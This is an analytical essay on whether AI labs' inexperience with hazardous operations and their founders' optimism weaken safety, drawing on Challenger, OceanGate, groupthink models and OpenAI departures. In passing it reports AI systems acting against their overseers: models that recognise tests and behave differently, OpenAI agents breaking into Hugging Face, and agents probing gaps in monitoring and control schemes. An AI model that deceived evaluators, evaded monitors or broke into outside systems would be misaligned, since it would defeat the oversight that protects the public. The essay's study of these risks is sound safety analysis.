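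Robinson then cited a warning from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that rapid progress in AI created a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If that is right, Robinson argued, trial and error has to end, because some errors may leave no chance to try again. It would then be necessary to get things nearly right the first time.

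He proposed that AI companies work as nuclear plants and busy airports do, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake does no serious harm. The companies don't have this skill, he argued in a line that Constantin quotes, "but other people do". He also wanted a new science of alignment, the problem of making AI systems respect human values, before anyone builds much stronger models. He pointed out that the field has not fully defined alignment, and that models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

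Robinson described his colleagues as "smart" and hard-working in a passage that appears in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), but he objected to the culture. As 爱范儿 summarises his view, Silicon Valley succeeded through extreme self-confidence, while dangerous technology calls for humility and wisdom about what caring for people involves. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes him as objecting to the optimistic assumption that problems will get sorted out. He seems to have seen optimism and inexperience as parts of one outlook.

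The most direct evidence on experience is a remark in the essay, reported by 爱范儿, that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience of aviation safety, nuclear safety or risk control in the financial system. This is one man's recollection, and people don't always know what their colleagues used to do. Still, if 1.5 per cent of the staff had such a background, and he knew the careers of 200 colleagues he had met at random, the chance that none of them had it would be only about 5 per cent. He also worked on safety, where one would expect to find such people. The share was therefore probably very small at OpenAI, though the remark is not evidence about Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or about the careers of the few people who approve training and releases.

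According to Constantin, OpenAI answered that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address the incidents, and the last directly answers the charge of recklessness, but OpenAI did not address hiring. Many readers online were more interested in Robinson's stock options than in his argument, and some wanted everyone who resigns for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they have sold. A financial interest might bias his judgement of OpenAI's culture, but it is very unlikely to have affected whether he had met a nuclear engineer.

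A more serious objection is that aviation and nuclear power learned their methods largely by trial and error. Airline procedures came from decades of investigating why aircraft crashed. Robinson can reply that AI companies can borrow these lessons without repeating the accidents. That reply works for the kinds of errors other industries have already made, such as an alarm that stops nothing, but not for problems peculiar to AI. This may be why he also asked for a new science.

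### What studies of novices found

Complete beginners are not necessarily overconfident. Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning showed this in 2018 with a game in which people diagnosed patients during an imaginary zombie outbreak. The symptoms were imperfect clues to each disease, and the players learned the right answer after every case. At first, their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. After a few cases, it rose quickly above their accuracy because they had built elaborate theories on very little evidence. Sanchez and Dunning called this the "beginner's bubble". Further mistakes made the players more careful, and their confidence levelled off for a while as their accuracy kept improving. Later, their confidence began to rise again.

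They found a similar pattern in surveys of financial knowledge. People's ratings of their own knowledge rose steeply in young adulthood, while their test scores rose slowly across adult life. The surveys compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time, so differences between generations could explain part of the pattern.

If the result carries over to AI labs, the most dangerous stage comes after a team has handled a few incidents and formed a theory of how models misbehave. A team that has never handled an incident might be warier. The players in the experiment received corrections after every case, but a lab gets no such correction about rare disasters, so its overconfidence could last much longer.

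Flying is closer to the critics' concern than a diagnosis game, because mistakes in flying can hurt people. In 2013 William Knecht fitted a curve to American private pilots' accident rates by total flight hours. The fitted rate rose at first and then fell, and the raised risk seemed to extend well past 2,000 hours. Overconfidence after early successes could explain the rise, but so could new pilots' tendency to choose easy routes and good weather before attempting harder flights.

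The largest study of founders' experience is about business success. Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones and colleagues used American tax and census records on 2.7 million people who had founded companies that later hired at least one employee. The founders' average age when they started their companies was about 42, but it was 45 among founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of companies. Founders who had worked for at least three years in the same narrow industry as their company were also much more likely to be in that group than founders with no experience in the industry.

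This is good evidence against the belief that youth and ignorance of an industry are advantages in business, but it has little to do with accidents. The heads of AI labs do have experience in their industry. Dario Amodei, for example, had worked on AI at Baidu, Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Azoulay's measure would count him as a veteran whether or not any of those employers had ever run anything dangerous. The finding that newly hired staff at Google were more optimistic in the company's internal prediction markets also concerns business forecasts. Only two of the sources described so far deal with physical harm, and neither is about organisations. They are Knecht's accident rates and the review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, which linked past experience of an event to less comparative optimism about it.

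### How a hazard analysis works

Industries with long experience of accidents use set procedures to find out how a system could cause harm before it does, rather than relying on each engineer's memory of past accidents. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, developed one such procedure, called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Engineers using older methods mostly look for parts that might break. STPA is based on Leveson's observation that many accidents happen even though every part works as designed, because the parts, or the people, give each other the wrong instructions.

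The analysis has four steps, which the researcher's unattended weekend run can illustrate. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as damage to other people's computers, and the conditions that could lead to those losses. In this run, the dangerous condition is that the model can reach a system outside the test environment. From this the analysts derive the constraint that if the model gains such access, the run must stop before the model can use it.

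They next draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The researcher sets the configuration. The monitor watches the network traffic and sends alerts to the engineer on call, and either of them can stop the run. Scheduling software carries out their commands and restarts jobs that crash.

In the third step, they ask how each command could be unsafe. STPA provides four possibilities, which might give these results for the command "stop the run".

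| How the command can be unsafe | What could happen | Rule that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The monitor sends an alert and leaves the run going | The monitor stops the run first and alerts the engineer afterwards |
| Somebody gives it and causes harm | Stopping the run also erases the log of what the model did | Logs go to a separate machine |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer reads the alert forty minutes later | No safeguard depends on a person responding within an hour |
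| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The scheduler treats the stopped run as a crash and restarts it | Only a named person can restart a run that the monitor has stopped |

The last step is to ask why each of these might happen. The engineer may have ignored the alert because the previous thirty were false. The monitor may have been unable to stop anything because the researcher turned that function off while fixing a fault and forgot to turn it back on. Such explanations lead to further rules, such as requiring a second person to approve any change to the monitor. The exercise doesn't require genius or a theory of machine intelligence. It is useful because it makes people consider dull possibilities that a clever person in a hurry would skip.

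In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for keeping an untrustworthy AI agent under control, and concluded that the method could find causes of failure that a less structured review might miss. He also observed that the frontier labs' published safety frameworks did not detail any structured method for identifying hazards. The frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, such as help with making a biological weapon, and list the protections the company will add once a model crosses them. This is useful, but it starts from the model's abilities, whereas the failures Robinson listed began with the company's own controls.

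The labs may do more than they publish. OpenAI has used hazard analysis at least once. In 2022 Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer whose earlier work had included nuclear plants, and several OpenAI researchers published a hazard analysis framework they had built for Codex, the company's code-writing model. OpenAI therefore knew of these methods before Robinson arrived, which makes it more puzzling that he met nobody with a background in them afterwards.

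STPA also has limits. It doesn't estimate probabilities, so a company can't use it to learn whether the remaining risk of an accident is one in a hundred or one in a million. Much of the evidence that it works better than older methods comes from its proponents, who compare how many scenarios each method finds. Those counts don't show whether using STPA leads to fewer accidents. Analysts also have to describe how each part of the system behaves, which is hard when one part is an AI model that may search for gaps in their diagram.

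### Challenger

By 1986, NASA had nearly everything that the critics say the AI labs lack. It had three decades of experience with rockets and used formal hazard analysis. It had listed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets among the parts whose failure would destroy the vehicle. It had also already lost three Apollo astronauts in a fire in 1967. On 28 January, after an unusually cold night, the rubber O-rings in one of the booster joints failed to seal. Hot gas escaped, the shuttle Challenger broke apart, and all seven people on board died.

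The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that people at NASA had put the chance of losing the vehicle on a flight at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman remarked that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

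Feynman took an outside view by comparing these answers with the record of other rockets. A safety official at the launch site had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Because new designs fail more often, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for a mature rocket. He thought NASA might get below 1 in 100 with special care, but probably couldn't reach 1 in 1,000.

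The shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights ended in disaster. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right, the chance of losing at least two flights was about 39 per cent. If the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, it was slightly under one in a million. The case shows that people in one organisation, with the same data, can differ by a factor of a thousand in their estimates of a danger, and that those nearest the hardware can be much closer to the truth.

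After years of work on the documents, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that experienced engineers, and not only managers, had come to accept damage to the O-rings. The design did not allow for any such damage. When engineers found erosion on one O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they investigated, decided that the joint had enough margin to be safe, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. They found more damage after later flights. Each time, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, found it only slightly worse, and widened the limits. Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for this process, in which people gradually come to treat as normal something their own standards once ruled out.

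Vaughan found that NASA's staff had mostly followed the rules. She rejected the common explanation that managers under pressure had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, although she thought schedule pressure had shaped what everybody regarded as reasonable. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold. Managers challenged them to prove the danger, and the engineers struggled to do so, partly because they had helped argue that earlier damage was acceptable. Thiokol's management then overruled them.

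This weakens the critics' premise in one respect, because normalization of deviance is a mistake that experienced people make. It takes many flights to get used to scorched seals, and someone who had joined the month before might have found them alarming. People who experience a hazard without a disaster can come to believe that the hazard is mild. Seeing their own organisation fail does not give them lasting protection either. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up after a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing. Foam had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. The board that investigated the loss concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational causes of the Challenger accident.

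Experience can still make a dangerous technology safer, despite the loss of two shuttles. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, the last of them the Thresher, with 129 people on board. It then set up the SUBSAFE programme, which requires documentary proof for every part that keeps water out or lets the vessel surface in an emergency. Since then the Navy has lost one submarine, the Scorpion in 1968, which it had not certified under the programme. Other improvements probably contributed to this large drop in losses.

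SUBSAFE's annual training covers the loss of the Thresher, so that recruits born after 1963 still learn about the failure. The programme also restricts the manager responsible for cost and schedule to options that a separate technical authority has already judged acceptable. The NASA engineers who put the risk of losing a Shuttle at 1 in 100 had no such power. If an AI lab hired twenty people from nuclear plants but gave them no say over training or releasing models, Challenger suggests that they would estimate the risk better than the managers but have little effect on decisions.

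### Specialists the labs already employ

The labs can fairly reply that they no longer rely only on young programmers. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI had it tested by more than 50 outside experts in fields including biological risk, cybersecurity and international security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board the following year. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced that they had built a tool to detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons.

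Most of these people know about the harm that someone could do with a model. A virologist, for example, can judge whether an answer would help to make a pathogen. Running a risky operation every day without an accident takes different knowledge, which is what Robinson missed, although a virologist who has worked in a high-security laboratory may have it too. Computer security specialists are an exception, because they are used to systems that fail when an intelligent opponent searches for the weak point, and they have practice in responding to breaches. Their experience may be more relevant to an escaping agent than that of anyone from a power station.

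The labs also draw on outsiders. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter written after OpenAI dismissed them, the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni recall that the company had encouraged staff to consult independent safety organisations. All three had come from AI research or from bodies that test AI, which is consistent with Robinson's remark. But Jasmine Wang had helped to lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after Piper Alpha. People without a background in the older industries can evidently learn their methods, though Korbak and colleagues do not describe how much the safety-case work influenced what OpenAI released.

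Expertise in older technologies may also apply poorly to AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly because they have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and because a reactor does not behave differently during an inspection. There are no comparable records for a model that can detect when it is being tested, and it may behave differently during the test. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had disagreed for years about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular and people get enough feedback to learn from it. A veteran of nuclear safety has that kind of intuition about maintenance, alarms and tired staff. Her guess about whether a more capable model will deceive its makers may be no better than a programmer's, and she might be overconfident in it.

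How much inexperience matters depends on the kind of failure. The incidents in Robinson's essay involved a misconfigured protection and a monitor that raised an alarm without stopping anything. Other industries have dealt with both problems for decades, and people from those industries would probably have caught some of these failures. The loss of control that Christiano described is closer to Castle Bravo, where experienced designers left the reaction that mattered out of their calculations.

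## How a founder's outlook becomes a company's

Companies, rather than founders alone, decide when to release a model, and a company's plans can be more optimistic than most of its employees are. In a small example from Google, sometime between 2005 and 2007, the company's official goals for six quarters in a row included hiring a senior executive for an important new project, and it failed each time. Employees could bet on such goals in an internal market, and they bet heavily against this one. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) quotes a senior executive who joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Management then changed its plans and filled the post in the following quarter.

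A company is optimistic, in this sense, if its plans and decisions depend on a rosier forecast than its own information supports. The staff's beliefs matter only insofar as they affect those decisions. NASA was optimistic about the shuttle despite its engineers' sober estimates of the risk of failure, because managers with far lower estimates made the final decisions. A founder can therefore make a company optimistic without persuading anyone, by keeping control of the important decisions. That is hard to do for long in a company with thousands of employees, so others usually have to share the founder's outlook for the company to stay optimistic.

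### Early choices, hiring and departures

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that organisations keep features they acquired when they were founded, an effect that later researchers called imprinting. In the 1990s James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton looked for it among young technology companies in Silicon Valley by asking how each founder had first imagined running the workforce. Companies whose founders had wanted formal bureaucracy later employed more managers and administrators than similar companies whose founders had wanted to rely on employees' loyalty. When a company abandoned its original model, more people quit, especially those who had been there longest.

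These findings concern staffing, and nobody has shown that a founder's attitude to danger persists in the same way, though it could. A lab that commits early to iterative deployment will build its schedules, monitoring tools and sales promises around that decision, and a more cautious successor to the founder would inherit all of them.

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in 1987 that organisations become uniform because people apply to places that suit them (attraction), organisations pick those who seem to fit (selection), and those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). In 1998 he and his colleagues compared the personalities of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations, and found that managers in the same organisation resembled one another more than chance would explain.

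Hiring and departures can change a company's average opinion a great deal even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that half of a lab's potential recruits think its work is dangerous, and that they are half as likely as the others to join. The lab hires 100 worried people and 200 unworried ones. If 30 per cent of the worried staff and 15 per cent of the rest leave each year, 34 worried and 123 unworried people remain after three years. The worried share has fallen from 50 per cent of the potential recruits to 22 per cent of the staff.

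Van den Steen (2010), in *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, explains why a sensible manager would hire like-minded people. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Van den Steen argued that when success depends on making correct decisions, people prefer colleagues who share their assumptions, because they trust such colleagues to "do the right thing". A founder who is sure that a model is safe will expect a candidate who would have delayed its release to make expensive mistakes, and so may reject that candidate without being vain or disliking criticism.

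Shared experience then brings beliefs closer together. Five people who have released four models without an accident have all learned from the same four releases, and their manager chose which models to release. In Van den Steen's model, the resulting culture is stronger among more important employees, and in older and more successful firms whose manager has strong beliefs. It also survives turnover because people who share the culture choose the replacements. He warns that when a strong culture accompanies good results, the success may have produced the shared beliefs. Employees at a lab could therefore come to agree more about safety because its products sell well, even if they have learned nothing new about safety.

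All of these mechanisms explain why a company's staff come to agree with its founder, but they can spread fear as easily as hope. Whether the staff become optimistic depends only on what the founder believes.

### Why a group might ignore a warning

Selective hiring does not explain why people who have all received the same bad news would ignore it. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, offers an explanation that requires no deception and no private information. Each member of a group chooses whether to work on a joint project (e = 1) or not (e = 0), and working costs c. Her eventual payoff is

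U = θ[αe + (1 − α)ē]

where ē is the share of the other members who work and θ is the value of the project. The smaller α is, the more her fate depends on what the others do. The project is good (θ = θH) with probability q and bad (θ = θL) otherwise, and everybody sees the same signal of which it is.

While members wait for the result, they also feel hope or dread equal to s times the payoff they expect. This can make denial worthwhile. After a warning, a member can accept that the project is bad and stop working, or she can put the warning out of her mind, carry on, and feel hopeful until the result comes in.

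This example assumes that a good project is worth 10 and a bad one −10, that 80 per cent of projects are good, and that working lowers a member's payoff by 1. It sets α to 0.2 and s to 0.25, and ignores discounting and any effort needed to forget. Bénabou's formula then gives these payoffs for one member after a warning.

| What the others do | What she does | Cost of working | Hope or dread | Final result | Total |
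|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face the warning | Faces it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Face the warning | Denies it | −1 | +2.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Deny the warning | Faces it | 0 | −2 | −8 | −10 |
| Deny the warning | Denies it | −1 | +1.5 | −10 | −9.5 |

She loses 0.5 by denying the warning if the others are realists, but gains 0.5 if they are deniers. Among deniers, she can't prevent the loss of 8 that the others are about to cause her, but denial spares her from dreading it. This makes denial the better choice even though it gives her less hope there (1.5, against 2.5 among realists). Her hope is weaker because she knows that she habitually ignores bad news, so she trusts her good impression of the project only 80 per cent. The same group with the same facts can therefore settle into realism, where everyone gets 0, or into denial, where everyone gets −9.5.

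Denial is contagious only if θL is negative, which means that people who carry on with a bad project harm their colleagues. If a bad project is merely less rewarding, the others' excess enthusiasm helps her, and the news becomes easier to face. For realism and denial both to be stable, the harm must also be large enough that

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

The right-hand side is the damage that the others' denial does to her, here 8. The left-hand side, here 4, grows with the gap between good and bad projects and with the share of projects that are bad. With these numbers, both outcomes are stable only if s, which measures how much people care about hope, is between about 0.21 and 0.30. Below that range everybody accepts the warning, and above it everybody denies it.

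Bénabou then adds a hierarchy to his model. Workers can lose their jobs if a manager ignores a danger, but the manager loses little if one worker ignores it. The workers' attitude to bad news therefore depends much more on the manager's than the reverse. A founder's optimism could spread this way even among people the founder did not choose. The model also implies that dissenters should be protected before bad news arrives, because afterwards the whole group may prefer not to hear them.

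According to the model, denial is most likely where a complex new technology usually turns out well but could end in disaster, and where people can't easily leave. AI researchers can change jobs more easily than most people, but they often hold shares that are hard to sell, and quitting wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe caused by another lab. A researcher who expects rival labs to go ahead whatever she does is in much the same position as a realist among deniers, so denial could spread between companies as well as within one.

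Bénabou's model shows how denial could be contagious, but he supports it with case studies rather than a direct test. He cites evidence from the American housing bubble that people close to a danger can sincerely overlook it. Managers who worked on mortgage securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. They were risking their own money, but their purchases don't show that they got their confidence from one another. The model also fits some lab employees badly, such as Evan Hubinger, who is not ignoring bad news to stay cheerful.

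### Google's prediction markets

Google's internal prediction markets provide a rare measure of optimism inside a technology company. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analyses the trades that 1,463 employees made between April 2005 and September 2007. Each security paid one unit of play money if a given outcome happened, so its price could be read as a probability. At the end of each quarter, traders exchanged their play money for raffle tickets, with about $10,000 in prizes.

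Outcomes that would be good for Google were overpriced by about 10 percentage points. The error was larger in markets with two possible answers, where traders paid an average of 46 for the outcome that was better for Google and got back about 20. Google's share price more than tripled during the study, so bad luck at the company probably doesn't explain the overpricing.

The optimism was limited to things employees controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time or an office would open. Forecasts of demand for Google's products and of outside events showed no such bias. AI labs may therefore be too optimistic about whether their own safeguards will work, since that is more like finishing a project than like an outside event.

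The bias also rose and fell with Google's share price. It was 4.4 points larger after a day on which the shares gained 2 per cent, and the effect disappeared a day later. The later analysis by Cowgill and Zitzewitz put the effect at 3 to 4 points. A small rise in the share price is almost no evidence about whether a particular piece of software will be ready by June, so mood is a more plausible explanation than information.

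Newly hired Google employees bet more optimistically than others. Most had come straight from university, and they may have mistaken the company's targets for forecasts. More experienced traders bet against this optimism, which had largely disappeared by the end of the period. The recruits seem to have arrived optimistic, rather than learning it at Google, and then become more realistic. It helped that every question was settled within three months.

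Opinions spread between Google employees who sat near each other. Cowgill and colleagues found that employees' bets resembled those of people sitting within a few feet of them, while bets made on different floors were no more alike than bets made in different cities. Google moved its staff to new desks about every 90 days, so the researchers could check whether like-minded people had merely chosen to sit together. They had not, since employees' bets did not resemble those of people they would sit near later.

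Some of the optimism may have been meant to impress management, since members of a project and their friends bet more optimistically on it. Cowgill and Zitzewitz accept that this played a part, but it can't easily explain the link between optimism and the share price. They also found almost no optimism in similar markets at Koch Industries, a conglomerate that makes chemicals and paper. But Koch's markets concerned outside events, and Google's staff were not optimistic about those either, so the comparison doesn't show that Koch's employees were less optimistic.

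### OceanGate

OceanGate was a small American company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. On 18 June 2023 its submersible, the Titan, imploded and killed all five people on board, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's co-founder and chief executive. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) traces how his view of safety rules became the company's.

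Rush chose a cylindrical carbon-fibre hull because it would be light, cheap to transport and roomy enough for five people. A senior engineer at ABS, an organisation that certifies ships and submersibles, told the investigators that he had not seen a cylindrical hull used below 1,000 metres. The Titanic lies at about 3,800 metres. In January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, an experienced submersible pilot, inspected the first Titan and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The next day he met Rush and other managers and argued for more tests of the hull.

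In the meeting, which Rush recorded, he said that OceanGate had hired the director for his careful approach to safety, but that this was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". He also said he wouldn't force people to join his "religion". Four days later, OceanGate fired the director.

In 2019 the director of engineering refused to approve dives to the Titanic, and soon afterwards a pilot found a large crack in the hull. OceanGate fired the engineer that July. By 2022 other managers had adopted Rush's attitude. When a contractor raised concerns about the navigation system, one of them told her she lacked an "explorer mindset" and said "we're cowboys", and the company sent her home early. A year later OceanGate had no director of engineering.

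Outsiders might have stopped this, but none had both the information and the power. No government or classification society had certified the Titan. The board knew mostly what Rush told it, and one member, a retired Coast Guard admiral, could not recall any member opposing a plan. The dismissed director complained to the federal workplace safety agency, which had a backlog and never began an investigation. OceanGate sued him, and he withdrew the complaint at the end of 2018. The U.S. Coast Guard concluded that early intervention might have led the company to comply with the rules or give up its Titanic dives.

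OceanGate's shortage of money is a plausible alternative explanation. In 2023 the company asked employees to go without pay for a time. It also hid the crack from its customers and counted the first hull's dives as part of the second hull's record, so its managers understood that some of the facts were alarming. But Rush had taken the first hull to 3,939 metres alone, and he was on board when the second one failed. He most likely believed the vessel was safe and misled other people about the evidence that it was not.

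No founder of a frontier lab has as much control as Rush had at OceanGate, where he was in effect also the safety officer and the main pilot. The case is still relevant to the proposal that AI labs should hire people from more dangerous industries, because OceanGate hired such a person and fired him when his experience led him to object.

### Departures from OpenAI

OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they feared what AI could do, so employees' worries about safety were consistent with its original purpose. The first large group of employees left around the end of 2020. It included Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, his sister Daniela, the vice-president of safety and policy, and several people who had worked on the language model GPT-3. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei has since said they believed that models would keep improving as they got larger,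 but that size alone would not make them safe. He has also said that arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive when you could pursue your own.

More safety staff left in 2024. In May, both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, and the company dissolved the team, which it had set up the year before to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. In October it dissolved a team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for such systems. In February 2026 it broke up its mission alignment team, less than 18 months after creating it. OpenAI moved the remaining members or their work to other teams. Later in 2026 it dismissed the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and in October David Robinson resigned.

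The best-known people who left in 2024 gave very different reasons.

| Who left | Role at OpenAI | Reason given | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it neared human-level AI | Founded a forecasting group |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-leader of Superalignment | Wanted to pursue a personal project, and was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
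| Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | Safety had taken second place to products | Joined Anthropic |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, worked on alignment | Wanted to concentrate on alignment, and had not lacked support | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Adviser on readiness for advanced AI | Wanted independence and more freedom to publish | Independent policy research |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president for research and safety | Wanted a change after almost seven years | Co-founded Thinking Machines Lab |

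Only Kokotajlo and Leike openly blamed OpenAI's handling of safety. The others may have held back criticism because, until May 2024, employees who left without promising never to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned.

People who leave a company may not be typical of its staff, so their opinions are weak evidence of what the staff think. This is less of a problem here, because Schneider's theory is about which employees leave. Testing it requires knowing whether worried employees left more often than others. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of human-level AI had fallen that year from about 30 to about 16. SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept about 67 per cent of its staff for two years. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, whereas the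 safety group shrank by about 14.

The gap is too large to be chance, but Kokotajlo was a critic and decided whom to count. The whole company also had a turbulent year after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. OpenAI's chief technology officer and chief research officer, neither of whom worked mainly on safety, both left in September 2024. Some safety staff would probably have left even if they had thought the company was careful enough.

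Pay could explain some of the exits, since rival labs pay enormous sums for such people, but it doesn't explain Kokotajlo's. He refused to sign the promise and expected to give up shares worth most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later said it would not take them. Strategy is a better general explanation. By 2024 OpenAI had a hugely popular product, and research with no immediate commercial use had to compete with it for computing power. A manager could take the danger seriously and still think safety work belonged in the product teams. But breaking up separate safety teams leaves fewer senior people whose main job is to raise objections.

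That loss of authority probably affected OpenAI more than any change in average opinion. Fourteen people are few in a company with well over a thousand employees, but Leike and Brundage had led teams and could take their concerns to senior management. But in early 2026 OpenAI recruited a new head of preparedness from Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI before leaving in 2021, returned as a board member, also in 2026. Some people who worry about AI risk are still at OpenAI, and Christiano, who is among the most worried, now has a vote on how the company is run.

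Anthropic's founding is the clearest case of people sorting themselves by belief, and it produced a company where fear of AI is common. People can join a frontier lab without thinking the technology is safe, but they usually have to think that this particular company should build it, because those who think nobody should are likely to work elsewhere. A lab could therefore fill with people who fear AI but overrate their own employer compared with other labs. A survey could test this by asking the staff of every lab which one is the most careful. If most people at each of five labs named their own, the majority would be wrong at four of them, because only one lab can be the most careful.

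Anthropic has lost safety staff too, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and left in February 2026, and Jacob Coxon, who left in September. Its safeguards have also failed in much the same mundane ways as OpenAI's. If founders' outlook were the main influence on how a lab handles danger, Anthropic should have differed more from OpenAI, because its founders had left OpenAI over that company's direction. The resemblance is easier to explain by what the two labs share, including competition with each other and a workforce with little experience of hazardous operations.

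## Whether AI labs underestimate the danger or accept it

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. All three kept building more powerful AI. They may never have thought the danger was as great as the statement implied, or they may have thought so and had reasons to go ahead anyway. In the second case, critics who call them optimists are wrong.

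Their warnings have since become more specific. In January 2026 Amodei argued in an essay that AI's unpredictability made disaster plausible but not inevitable. According to Semafor, he criticised both "doomerism" and people who dismiss the risks. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Altman called the break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he also said the industry might have to pace its work so that society could prepare.

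OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Six days later, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of what the Hugging Face breach had revealed about misaligned agents. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed. Hassabis said the details needed refining but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

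Sam Altman told Fortune that OpenAI should neither train nor release a model without a credible safety case, in an interview published on 15 September, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, has sounded more cheerful. He greeted the launch of Astra that month with "Welcome to the AGI era", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at most economically useful work. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), he and the analyst Ben Thompson debated whether OpenAI had taken security seriously before the breach.

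In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that the chance of disaster from building AI depends on what the builders do, and that the right choices can make it very small. He rejected the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. He still opposed a pause, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

None of these statements gives the probability that a particular training run or release will go badly, which is what a decision to go ahead depends on. Someone can believe that AI may kill everybody within ten years and that next month's model is harmless. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten covers a whole decade of work by every lab. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) reports that Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, also wrote that there was not yet a plan for aligning AI much smarter than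 people. A lab can therefore take the eventual danger seriously and still be too hopeful about each step towards it.

### Are the warnings sincere?

Some people think the lab leaders exaggerate the danger. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was surprised in July that the discussion was "so filled with doom", Semafor reported. In September President Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*.

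Others suspect that the labs' warnings are a sales technique. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising a product as so good that it is dangerous. In June 2026 the company suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public.

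The law professor Peter Salib had already replied to this suspicion in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024). He pointed out that companies do not normally tell customers that a product might kill them and their families, and that makers of cigarettes and opioids did the opposite. The comparison is imperfect, because a warning about cigarettes makes them less attractive, whereas a warning that AI may become overwhelmingly powerful also advertises its power. Amodei's early work is better evidence of sincerity, since he was working on AI's risks by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed and long before he had a product to sell.

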